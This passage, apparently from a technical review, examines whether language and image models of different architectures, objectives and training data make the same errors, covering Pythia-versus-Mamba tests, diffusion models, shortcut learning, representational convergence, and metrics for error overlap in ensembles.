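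That overlap can't show that the same facts are hard for both architectures. Pythia made 187 factual errors and Mamba 195. Because both models failed on nearly every question, they would have shared about 182 errors even if their errors had been independent. The result does show that removing attention did not give the model the missing facts, but a difference between the architectures might appear on easier questions. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that both models were near the floor and that attention could still play a smaller part in recall.

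In the second test, Sadi and colleagues planted false statements in the text that a model reads. They took 111 facts, such as the capital of Australia, and put a false version of each ("The capital of Australia is Sydney") among true but unrelated statements. The texts had 9 or 31 lines, with the false line first, in the middle or last, which gave 666 items for each model.

| Pair (Pythia / Mamba) | Falsehood repeated by Pythia, of 666 | Falsehood repeated by Mamba, of 666 | Known facts, 31 lines: Pythia | Known facts, 31 lines: Mamba |
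|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 646 | 427 | 80 of 87 | 28 of 87 |
| 1B / 790M | 653 | 542 | 73 of 78 | 40 of 78 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 648 | 186 | 235 of 243 | 63 of 243 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 650 | 566 | 264 of 279 | 210 of 279 |

In all four of these pairs, Pythia repeated the falsehood more often than Mamba. At 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia alone repeated it on 90 items and Mamba alone on 6. Sadi and colleagues left out the smallest pair because those models often failed to read the planted line.

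Mamba might have been less affected by the falsehoods only because it had learned more of the facts. The last two columns therefore cover items that both models answered correctly without a text, and the gap remains. Mamba might instead have missed the planted line. To check, Sadi and colleagues planted true statements about facts that the model had not learned. Mamba-2.8B found 7 of 8 answers in the longer texts and Mamba-790M found all 14, so these models could retrieve the line when it was their only source. Eight facts are too few for a precise estimate, though, and a line might be harder to retrieve when it conflicts with something the model has learned.

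Four transformers from other families repeated the falsehood on at least 98.8 per cent of the longer texts, so the behaviour is not limited to Pythia. The resistance might be specific to Mamba, the only state-space family in the study. Pythia and Mamba also differ in their training settings and in other parts of their design, so the result can be attributed only to the whole architecture and its settings, not to attention alone.

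Mamba's behaviour varied irregularly with size. On the longer texts, the four models, from 370M to the largest, repeated the falsehood 51, 71, 29 and 76 per cent of the time. Some of this variation could come from the random seed, because there was only one trained model of each family at each size. The significance tests also overstate the evidence, because they treat the 666 items as independent although they contain only 111 facts. But chance is unlikely to explain the overall difference, because the gaps are large and all four pairs differ in the same direction.

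A more basic problem is that it is unclear what counts as an error. The prompt told the models to use only the text, and the question began "According to the text", so "Sydney" is a correct answer even though it is false about Australia. On this reading, Pythia followed the instruction and Mamba often did not. The experiment shows that the two architectures respond differently when the text conflicts with their own knowledge. Whether that difference is a strength depends on whether the text or the model's knowledge is more reliable.

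### One blind spot moves and another stays

By the ladder's measure, the two largest Pythia and Mamba models differed on at most 6 of 200 obscure questions (3 per cent), where exactly one of them was right. They differed on 96 of 666 planted falsehoods (14 per cent), where exactly one repeated the false statement. The 1.4B pair differed on 462 of those same falsehoods (69 per cent). How much two models differ therefore depends heavily on the inputs.

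The image ladder could easily miss a difference of this kind because its main figures are averages over the whole ImageNet test set. Sadi and colleagues instead chose inputs where they had reason to expect attention to matter.

Changing the architecture can thus change one kind of failure without changing another. This makes sense if the two have different causes. A model can't recall a fact it never learned, and Pythia and Mamba learned from the same text. How much a model relies on its prompt over what it learned in training depends more on how it processes text. Disagreement between Pythia and Mamba in an ensemble might therefore reveal some planted falsehoods, but the ensemble would still lack most of the obscure facts.

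One plausible explanation for Mamba's behaviour is that it relies more on nearby words. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) compares a transformer and a Mamba model, each with a billion parameters and trained on 60 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and finds that Mamba draws mostly on nearby text. Consistent with this, Mamba repeated planted lines less often in longer texts, while Pythia's rate barely changed. But this does not explain why, over the four pairs, Mamba repeated the falsehood least often when it was in the middle (47 per cent) rather than when it came first (60 per cent), furthest from the question.

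Mamba and transformer models still represent items in partly similar ways. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) compares a Mamba model with four transformers by checking how often two models agree on which item is most similar to a given one. On one set of items, agreement in the final layer averaged 39 per cent between transformers and 23 per cent between Mamba and a transformer. Even the weakest pair involving Mamba agreed at least 35 times as often as expected by chance. At three quarters of the models' depth, the gap was close to zero.

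### Writing from left to right or in any order

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write from left to right, one token at a time. A masked diffusion model starts with hidden tokens and fills them in over several rounds, not necessarily from left to right. This changes both the training objective and how the model produces an answer.

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) closely compares diffusion and autoregressive models. It keeps the architecture and data preparation fixed and changes only the order in which the models learn to predict tokens, though this change also lets a diffusion model use words on both sides of a gap. It aims to show which kind learns more from limited data, not whether the two make the same mistakes.

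Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained a small model of each kind on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories. The autoregressive model began 99.8 per cent of its stories with the same word, while 93.4 per cent of the diffusion model's stories had a unique five-word opening. These figures measure variety within each model's outputs, not whether the two models would fail on the same questions.

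*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) studied factual errors in two pairs of models. Dream-7B, a diffusion model, started from the trained parameters of the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B, so the two shared much of their knowledge. The other pair, the diffusion model LLaDA-8B and the autoregressive LLaMA-3-8B, had similar designs and sizes. On precise questions about facts in Wikipedia, Dream was right 6 per cent of the time and Qwen 9 per cent, while LLaDA was right 4 per cent of the time and LLaMA 10 per cent. As with Mamba, changing the method did not supply missing facts, and if anything the diffusion models did worse.

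The diffusion models also failed in new ways. Guo and Tan describe answers that stopped abruptly, broke down into meaningless fragments, or switched to an unrelated topic such as a coding tutorial. They attribute the switches to a stray word that the model fills in too early and then generates text to connect to the question. An ensemble might be able to discard such answers, because a coding tutorial in reply to a history question is easier to spot than a plausible false date. But these failures occur in addition to the ordinary factual errors.

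The kind of task also matters for models that describe pictures. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares Dimple, a diffusion model, with LLaVA-Next, an autoregressive model trained on the same data. Both scored 88 per cent when tested on whether an object was in a picture, but Dimple mentioned absent objects more often when the models wrote free descriptions. Making Dimple write in an autoregressive style, without retraining it, reduced these mistakes, so some of them came from how it wrote rather than what it had learned.

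Similar overall scores are weak evidence that two models share their errors. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (2026) finds comparable accuracy for DiffusionGemma and its autoregressive sibling on arithmetic, factual questions and structured output. It used only about 30 prompts for each task, so it could have missed a moderate difference even in accuracy.

Zhen, Lin and colleagues (2026) address shared failures more directly in *DLLM Agent*. They trained an autoregressive and a diffusion model, each with about 7 billion parameters, on the same records of web research and gave both the same tools. Each model correctly answered 17 of 110 difficult questions (15.5 per cent), but Zhen and colleagues report that the two tended to succeed on different questions. The autoregressive model was better at following a chain of linked facts, and the diffusion model was better at finding an answer that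 met several conditions.

This kind of difference would make an ensemble useful, but each model solved only 17 questions, divided among four types. The totals would be the same whether the models solved the same 17 questions or 34 different ones between them, so the pair's oracle accuracy could be anywhere from 15.5 to 31 per cent. A model that succeeds so rarely might also solve different questions if retrained with a new seed. Separating the effect of diffusion from chance would require at least a second training run of each model and a count of the questions that each pair solved in common.

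## Why models of different design can learn the same errors

Changing a model's architecture or objective removes an error only if the architecture or objective caused it. Many errors come from what the members of an ensemble share, such as training data, labels or descent from the same earlier model. Some researchers argue that capable networks of any design are converging on the same internal representation of the world. If they are right, structural diversity may become harder to obtain as models improve.

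### Information that the training data lack

The largest Pythia and Mamba models failed on almost all the same obscure questions, probably because of gaps in their shared training text. When a fact is missing from that text, a model has to guess from related patterns. Suppose the text never mentions where two countries signed a minor treaty, but it mentions one country's capital far more often than any other city there. Models trained on it will tend to answer with the capital, and if the treaty was signed elsewhere, they will tend to give the same wrong answer. If nothing in the text favours a particular guess, the models still fail on the same question, but their answers vary.

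Two language models trained on largely the same web pages share most of their gaps in knowledge, because a different architecture does not supply facts missing from the data. A new source of data can supply them. Different kinds of data also leave out different things. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) notes that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, and that a picture can hardly convey a belief in freedom of speech.

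### Misleading cues

Shortcut learning means relying on a cue that predicts the training labels but is not the one people intended the model to use, as when a classifier recognises cars by the highways they are on. Such a cue can mislead even a perfect learner.

Suppose half the training photographs show a car. The background (highway or field) matches the label 95 per cent of the time, and the object's shape, as far as a network can make it out, matches it 90 per cent of the time. The two cues err independently. For a car in a field, the shape gives odds of 9 to 1 for "car" and the background gives odds of 19 to 1 against. The combined odds are 19 to 9 against, so the probability of "not car" is 0.68. The best possible classifier for these data therefore gets the photograph wrong, and so does any model that comes close to it, whatever its architecture. Adding enough photographs of cars in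 fields to bring the background's reliability below 90 per cent would correct the error in all these models.

Some predictive cues are invisible to people. An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that people don't notice the change, but a network misclassifies it. These examples often transfer, meaning that an alteration computed for one network also fools others with different architectures and separately drawn training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced this transfer to patterns that predict the label but are fragile.

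They define a feature f as any number computed from an image x, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled y = −1 and y = +1, a feature is useful if E[y·f(x)] is positive, so that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an adversary makes the worst permitted alteration δ to every image:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0.

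A useful feature that fails this second test is fragile. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues assigned a new class to each training image from CIFAR-10. They altered each image imperceptibly until a standard network put it in the new class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the results look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. Yet networks trained on them classified normal, correctly labelled test images with 63.3 per cent accuracy when the new classes were random and 43.7 per cent when every original class had a fixed replacement. Ordinary training gave 95.3 per cent, and guessing would give 10 per cent. With fixed replacements, the visible content of the images points to the wrong class, so the networks must have learned from the tiny alterations.

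Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on relabelled images of this kind, made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This supports the idea that adversarial examples transfer because different networks rely on the same fragile features, though the evidence is a correlation among five architectures. Adversarial examples also have other causes. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer, and new networks trained on them learned nothing useful. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) later argued that fragile and robust features are entangled, so the fragile ones may be less alien to people than they appear.

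Changing the training objective or data can reduce this shared weakness. Adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile features by training it on examples altered to fool it. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images so that they contained mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced fairly robust networks, including some with a different architecture. The weakness therefore depends at least partly on the data.

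### A preference for simple solutions

In the highway example, the misleading cue was the more reliable one. Networks can also learn the wrong cue when the right one predicts just as well, because training by gradient descent tends to find simple solutions. In one experiment from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues joined each photograph of a car or truck to a handwritten digit, always a zero for cars and a one for trucks. Either half was enough to identify the class. The trained networks relied almost entirely on the digit, and their accuracy fell to about the level of guessing when the researchers shuffled the digits among the test images.

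They also found that combining independently trained networks can fail to solve the problem. Mixing architectures will not help either if the digit is simpler than the photograph for all of them to learn. A better remedy is to add training images in which the digit and photograph indicate different classes, or to use an objective that penalises members for relying on the same cue.

Natural images rarely have such a sharp contrast between an easy cue and a hard one, so the effect is probably weaker in practice. There also isn't always a single simplest solution. The transformers that learned to track rearranged objects used one of two methods, and for GPT-2 models the random seed determined which.

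### Wrong labels

The effect of labelling mistakes depends strongly on whether they follow a pattern. If annotators label a random fifth of all vans as cars, "van" is still the best answer for any van, and a model that does not memorise individual mistakes will learn it. If they label most vans with side windows as cars, the best answer for such a van, judged by the labels, is "car", so every good learner makes the same mistake. A test set labelled by the same annotators will not reveal the mistake, because "car" is marked as correct there too.

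Evidence from real models is less direct. Fitting four networks to ImageNet's labels made their errors more like those of ResNet-50, but it also exposed them to the same extra photographs, so the labels may not be the only cause. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to exaggerate the biases in their data less and reproduce them more accurately. If so, models trained on the same biased labels will have increasingly similar biases as they grow. To remove a systematic labelling error, annotators who don't share it need to relabel the test set as well as one ensemble member's training data.

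### Common ancestry and similar preference training

Models can inherit errors from one another, as fine-tuned copies do from their checkpoint. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model, so it is trained on the teacher's mistakes as well. Text written by one model can have a similar but weaker effect when it ends up in another model's training data.

These routes can carry errors between models of different designs, because a student need not share its teacher's architecture. The diffusion model Dream-7B, for example, started from the parameters of the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B. Such connections are not always clear from a model's name. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) lists Nemotron-8B as a member of the LLaMA family. Huh and colleagues note that more and more systems are built on one of a few pretrained models. To avoid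 inherited errors, an ensemble needs members with no common ancestor or teacher, which is expensive to arrange and hard to verify when developers do not publish their training data.

Preference training could produce similar habits in models that don't share a base model. Developers fine-tune language models on people's judgments of which answer is better. If raters at several companies prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance, models from all those companies will learn to guess confidently. Giving raters different instructions would remove that shared incentive, but the models would still lack the knowledge they need to answer correctly.

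There is little direct evidence on how many shared errors come from preference training. Usama and Chang found that instruction-tuned models had more similar internal representations on problems that most of them failed than on problems that most of them solved. This pattern was stronger in four models without instruction tuning, so instruction tuning can't be its source. Because the study compared representations rather than answers, it does not show whether tuning makes models give the same wrong answers.

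### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the idea after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In their analogy, photographs and texts are the shadows, and networks trained on either learn more and more about the world that produced them.

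A representation is a function f that turns an input into a list of numbers, such as the activity in one layer of a network. The similarity of two inputs is the inner product ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩, and two models are aligned if they treat the same inputs as similar. This definition let Huh and colleagues compare an image model with a language model, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each pair, they found the ten nearest pictures according to the image model and the ten nearest captions according to the language model, then calculated the share that came from the same pairs. With 1,024 pairs, unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01.

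They suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and a preference for simplicity narrows the choice further. They also give a proof for an idealised world. A contrastive learner, which learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs, ends up with the similarity

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = ln[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant,

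where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If every event produces exactly one image and one caption, and no two events share either, these probabilities are the same for images and captions. Both learners therefore arrive at the same similarities. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real observations lose information, so the proof does not strictly apply to them.

Measurements by Huh and colleagues partly supported this idea. Among 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and datasets, those that performed well on a wide range of tasks were more aligned with one another than those that performed badly. Better language models were also more aligned with vision models, but their alignment score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

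### Disputes over the measurements

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can appear more aligned for purely statistical reasons. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) scores two representations from 0 to 1 by comparing the similarities among all inputs at once. For two unrelated representations with d numbers per input, the expected score is above zero and grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of inputs. Reporting the best match among all pairs of layers also inflates the score, especially for deeper models, which have more pairs to choose from.

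To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and recalculated the best match each time. They counted only the part of the real score s above a threshold τ that scores from shuffled data rarely exceed, rescaled as (s − τ)/(1 − τ). Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction reduced the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close neighbours but not on the overall arrangement of inputs.

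Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also questioned the neighbour measure. In a pool of only 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest to a given picture may not be very similar to it, and two models can pick the same ones because there are few alternatives. When the pool grew to 15 million pictures, the overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that processed the same type of input still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with pools of a million or more. The image–language score held steady only when the number of neighbours grew with the pool, which suggests that the two models share broad categories but not fine detail. The link between ability and alignment also weakened. Recent language models that did better on reasoning benchmarks were no longer more aligned with vision models, though the trend partly continued on tests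 closer to ordinary text prediction.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) argues that these studies disagree partly because their tests differ in strictness. Finding the same ten neighbours among 15 million pictures is much harder than among 1,024, so some of the fall in overlap reflects the harder test. The harder test can't explain the whole fall, because models with the same type of input overlapped far more on it. The paper also shows that correcting the best match over all layers can itself remove the CKA trend. In comparisons of fixed layers, either in the middle or at the end, corrected CKA still rose with the size of the language model. The paper therefore leaves overall convergence as an open question.

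Other critics question whether alignment shows that models represent reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), some of the apparent alignment may reflect spurious correlations. Models trained on data with the same misleading pattern could therefore align closely while sharing the same errors about the world.

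Most of this dispute concerns images and text, but the members of an ensemble usually process the same type of input, and the evidence of similarity is stronger for such models. Koepke and colleagues found that six language models from several families ranked the similarities among descriptions of objects in the same class almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

### A state-space model and a transformer, feature by feature

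In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for concepts shared by a small Mamba model and a small Pythia model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which should be active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as a date or a web address.

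The researchers ran Mamba and Pythia on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and recorded where each feature was active. For every Mamba feature, they found the Pythia feature with the greatest overlap. They measured overlap as the number of tokens where both features were active divided by the number where at least one was. They counted an overlap above 0.35 as strong alignment, and 12,285 of 12,288 Mamba features (99.98 per cent) met that threshold.

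That percentage is much weaker evidence than it sounds. Nagaraj and colleagues chose the cut-off after seeing that the best matches ranged from 0.23 to 0.41. Even at 0.41, two features that are each active on 100 tokens share only about 58 of them. Each Mamba feature also had 32,768 Pythia features to match with, which raises the best overlap expected by chance. They did not measure that chance level, and it could be high if some features are active very often. For example, two unrelated features that are each active on 55 per cent of tokens would have an overlap of 0.38. The experiment therefore can't establish that the two architectures learn the same concepts, though Nagaraj and colleagues cite a separate comparison that used correlations instead and found broad similarity.

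### Similar representations, different answers

Usama and Chang tested whether models with similar representations also solve problems in the same way. They gave language models 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Among 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, average CKA, a measure of how similar two models' representations are, was higher on questions that at most four models answered correctly (0.897) than on questions that at least ten answered correctly (0.830). They then grouped the questions by the answers each pair of models gave.

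| Answers given by the pair | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Both right | 0.897 |
| One right, one wrong | 0.935 |
| Both wrong | 0.959 |
| Same answer | 0.906 |
| Different answers | 0.951 |

Two models' internal representations were most similar when both models were wrong, which fits poorly with the idea that models become similar by representing reality correctly. But the representations were also more similar when the models gave different answers than when they gave the same one, so similar representations don't imply identical errors.

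The exact CKA values deserve caution because comparing long lists of numbers on only about 200 questions inflates them, as Gröger and colleagues showed. The direction of the difference is more secure because the two groups of questions were similar in size, and the overlap of nearest neighbours was also higher on hard questions (0.645) than on easy ones (0.584). The difference was clear for science and misconceptions, negligible for common sense, and reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so successful models have to work alike, but they have not tested this explanation.

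Some of the similarity exists before training. Untrained models with random parameters had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so training had made the models less alike.

The models' internal activity also diverged as they approached an answer. Usama and Chang divided each network at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would be right. The similarity in activity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They interpret this as the models reading the question similarly and then reasoning differently. The drop is compatible with different reasoning, but CKA does not measure reasoning directly.

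They recommend choosing ensemble members by how much their outputs differ rather than how much their representations differ. The series of image classifiers supports this advice, since similarity between the models' representations poorly predicted how much their errors overlapped.

### Whether accurate models simply approach the truth

Much of the agreement between strong models must come from their accuracy, because greater accuracy produces more agreement even when models share no flaws. Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of a set of questions correctly and err independently. Both are right on 64 per cent of the questions and both are wrong on 4 per cent. If each is 90 per cent accurate instead, both are right on 81 per cent and both are wrong on 1 per cent.

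It does not explain why two models that are both wrong would choose the same wrong answer. If the three wrong options were equally likely and the models chose independently, they would pick the same one a third of the time. A higher rate means that something makes both models favour a particular wrong answer.

Models could also make the same error because they share partial knowledge. If two models can both rule out the same two wrong options on a four-option question, only one wrong option remains, so they give the same answer whenever both are wrong. Their shared mistake may then be a near miss on a hard question. Comparing the models' errors with people's can help to identify the cause. If people who get the question wrong tend to choose the same option as the models, it may simply be a plausible answer. If people rarely choose it, shared data, labels or ancestry become more likely causes.

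Adversarial examples that transfer between models are hard to explain as near misses, because a person sees the right answer at once while networks of several designs get it wrong. By learning fragile patterns, these networks model their training data more accurately, since the patterns do predict the label there, just as highways predict cars in the earlier example. When the training data misrepresent the world, learning them more accurately makes models more alike in their mistakes as well as in their correct answers.

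## How to tell the two kinds of diversity apart

Two models may fail on the same questions because they share an assumption, because the questions are hard, or because the answer key is wrong. Telling these causes apart requires comparing how much errors overlap between models that share the assumption and between models that do not.

### Measuring overlap between two models

The simplest measure is disagreement, the share of inputs on which two models give different answers. It needs no labels, but it doesn't show which model is right. With labels, one can instead calculate error inconsistency, the share of inputs that exactly one model gets right. When there are more than two possible answers, disagreement may be larger than error inconsistency, because it also includes inputs on which the models give different wrong answers.

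Both measures depend on accuracy. If two models are each right 95 per cent of the time, exactly one of them can be right on at most 10 per cent of inputs, however different they are. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compared image classifiers with people, introduced error consistency to correct for this. Let a₁ and a₂ be the two accuracies, and let c_obs be the share of inputs on which the models are both right or both wrong. If their errors were independent, that share would be

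c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

Error consistency is the excess over this level, as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

It is 0 when the errors overlap as much as independent errors would, negative when they overlap less, and 1 when the models fail on exactly the same inputs.

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of 1,000 items correctly. Each makes 200 errors, and independent errors would coincide on 40 items. c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68.

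| Shared errors | Both right | Exactly one right | c_obs | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 720 | 160 | 0.84 | 0.16/0.32 = 0.5 |
| 60 | 660 | 280 | 0.72 | 0.04/0.32 = 0.125 |

The name is slightly misleading because the calculation also counts shared correct answers. *Beyond accuracy* defends the name by arguing that accurate models agree on most items anyway, so their few errors provide most of the information.

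When two models are equally accurate, error consistency equals the ordinary correlation between their errors. If their accuracies differ, error consistency cannot reach 1, so a low score may reflect the gap in accuracy. For example, a model with 90 per cent accuracy and one with 70 per cent score at most 0.41, even if the weaker model fails on every item the stronger one misses.

Error consistency also does not account for which wrong answer each model gives. A separate measure, agreement when both are wrong, is the share of items missed by both models on which they give the same answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this share with the level expected from random choice, which was 0.127 on one of its datasets. The measure does not reflect how often both models fail, so two models that share only five errors score 1 if they give the same wrong answer each time.

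Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined the two ideas in a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. For multiple-choice questions, let p₁(o) and p₂(o) be the probabilities that the models give to option o, and let p̄₁ and p̄₂ be the average probabilities that they give to the correct option. Then

c_obs = mean over questions of Σ p₁(o)p₂(o),

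c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × mean of 1/(number of options − 1),

and CAPA is again (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp). The sum in c_obs is the probability that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The factor 1/(number of options − 1) is the chance that two wrong answers match when all wrong options are equally attractive.

For the pair with 120 shared errors, assume that every question has four options and each model puts all its probability on one of them. CAPA is then 0.45 if the models choose the same wrong option on 90 of the 120 items, and 0.31 if they do so on 40. Error consistency is 0.5 in both cases. Forty matches is the number expected if the models choose independently among the three wrong options, so the 0.31 comes entirely from missing the same questions.

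Because CAPA uses probabilities, a low value can mean that the models are uncertain rather than different. For example, two identical models that always give each of two options a probability of 0.5 have a CAPA of 0, because their sampled answers would agree no more often than independent ones. When developers do not release probabilities, Goel and colleagues assign a probability of 1 to the option the model chose. With only two options, CAPA then equals error consistency.

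### From pairs to whole ensembles

One way to summarise many pairs is to put the correlations between all members' errors into a matrix and calculate its participation ratio. If the matrix has eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_M, the ratio is

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² = M / (1 + (M − 1)q),

where q is the average squared correlation between two different members. The ratio is M when the errors are uncorrelated and 1 when they are identical.

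In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) found a participation ratio of 2.86 for 17 models that answer questions about pictures, and interpreted it as the statistical power of fewer than three independent voters. This is an overestimate, because the correlations average about 0.55, for which the earlier formula for the effective number of members gives only about 1.75. The participation ratio is higher because it uses squared correlations, and squaring shrinks moderate values. Squaring also removes the sign, so a negative correlation, which helps an ensemble, lowers the ratio as much as a positive one of the same size.

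The co-failure rate β is the share of items that every member gets wrong, and it limits how much voting or selection can improve accuracy. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that the largest possible gain over the best single member is that member's error rate minus β. If the best member is wrong on 15 per cent of items and β is 5 per cent, no rule for choosing among the members' answers can gain more than 10 percentage points.

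Estimates of β usually depend on a few items. In one of Chen's tests, all models failed on 6 of 200 questions, which gives a β of 3 per cent with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.1 to 6.4 per cent. Adding a member can lower β but never raise it, so β can be compared only between ensembles of the same size.

With three or more members, β cannot be calculated from pairwise figures. Chen proves this with an example. Three models are each wrong on half of all items, and every pair is wrong together on a quarter, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. The errors of models 1 and 2 are independent, and Chen considers three possible rules for model 3.

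| When model 3 is wrong | None wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All wrong (β) | Majority vote wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When exactly one of the others is wrong | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Independently of the others | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| When the others are both right or both wrong | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In all three rows, error consistency is 0 for every pair and the participation ratio is 3. Yet β ranges from 0 to 1/4, and the vote's error falls as β rises. Pairwise figures only limit β, which cannot exceed the rate at which any pair fails together. The version of CAPA for larger groups has the same weakness because it averages observed and expected agreement over pairs.

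The problem gets worse as ensembles grow. Suppose that every model fails on the same 5 per cent of questions, and that each fails independently on 20 per cent of the rest. Then the share of questions that all M models get wrong is β = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^M, which is 8.8 per cent for two models and approaches 5 per cent as M grows. The Gaussian copula, a common statistical model, treats an error as a hidden, normally distributed score falling below a threshold. When fitted to pairs of these models, it gives the correct β for two models, but its predicted β falls towards zero as more are added.

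Chen found such a gap among 67 language models, where β on a set of mathematics problems was about 2.5 times the copula's prediction. An earlier version of the analysis gave a ratio of 32 because it used the correlation between the recorded errors instead of that between the hidden scores. The reliable way to find β is to count the items that every model misses.

### Separating the seed from the recipe

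None of these measures identifies the source of a difference. To find it, a researcher must first list the members' architectures, objectives, training data, labels, checkpoints and teachers, and see which of these they share.

For systems built around language models, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, recommend comparing the whole configuration, including instructions, memory and tools. Anything left out of the comparison remains a possible cause of shared errors. For example, two unrelated models can fail together because they received the same faulty search results. Shared ancestry can also be visible in the models' answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that two Llama models of different sizes gave the same answer in 97 per cent of the cases where both were wrong, probably because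 one was built on a relative of the other.

The next step is to compare models that differ only in their seeds with models that differ in one ingredient, and with models that differ in several. Each recipe needs more than one seed. Let recipes A and B have difficulty functions θA and θB. For one model from each recipe, the probability that exactly one of them fails on a given input is θA(1 − θB) + θB(1 − θA). Taking the mean over inputs and rearranging gives

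inconsistency of a mixed pair = E[θA(1 − θA)] + E[θB(1 − θB)] + E[(θA − θB)²].

An AA pair has an inconsistency of 2E[θA(1 − θA)], and a BB pair has 2E[θB(1 − θB)]. Their average, E[θA(1 − θA)] + E[θB(1 − θB)], is the parametric part, because inconsistency between models from the same recipe comes from the seed alone. The term E[(θA − θB)²] is the structural part, and it is zero only if almost every input is equally hard for both recipes.

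A researcher estimates the structural part by subtracting the average inconsistency of same-recipe pairs from that of mixed pairs. Five models from each of two recipes give 20 same-recipe pairs and 25 mixed pairs.

In an earlier example, each of two recipes failed half the time on its own hard tenth of inputs and 1 per cent of the time elsewhere. Same-recipe pairs then have an inconsistency of 6.8 per cent and mixed pairs 11.6 per cent. The structural part is the difference, 4.8 percentage points. More than half of the disagreement in a mixed pair would therefore have appeared even if both models had used the same recipe.

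Measuring how much diversity comes from architecture requires several seeds of each model, as the image classifiers studied by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues show. Their base network had an inconsistency of 8.5 per cent with a reseeded copy and 14.7 per cent with a vision transformer. If two seeds of the transformer also had an inconsistency of 8.5 per cent, the change of architecture would account for about 6 of the 14.7 points. Without a figure for two seeds of the transformer, this is a guess. Most comparisons of commercial language models have the same problem, because outsiders have one finished model of each kind and can't retrain it.

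The recipes' accuracy has to match as well. If A fails with probability 0.01 on every input and B with probability 0.21, the structural part is 0.2² = 0.04, or 4 points, even though B is never the better choice. In general, the structural part equals the squared difference between the recipes' average error rates plus the variance of θA − θB over inputs. Only the variance shows that different inputs are hard for the two recipes. A researcher can choose recipes of similar accuracy or subtract the squared difference.

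Chen ran a matched comparison with language models, without retraining any of them. One ensemble voted among repeated answers from the best model, and the other voted among answers from different models, whose accuracies ranged from 74 to 86.5 per cent. With three answers each, the ensemble of different models did better by an average of 2.7 percentage points over 60 random divisions of the data. The estimate from a single division was 5.5 points, so repeating the split is worthwhile. Repeated answers from one model share every parameter, so they probably vary less than answers from retrained copies would. The comparison may therefore overstate how much more is gained by changing the model than by changing the seed.

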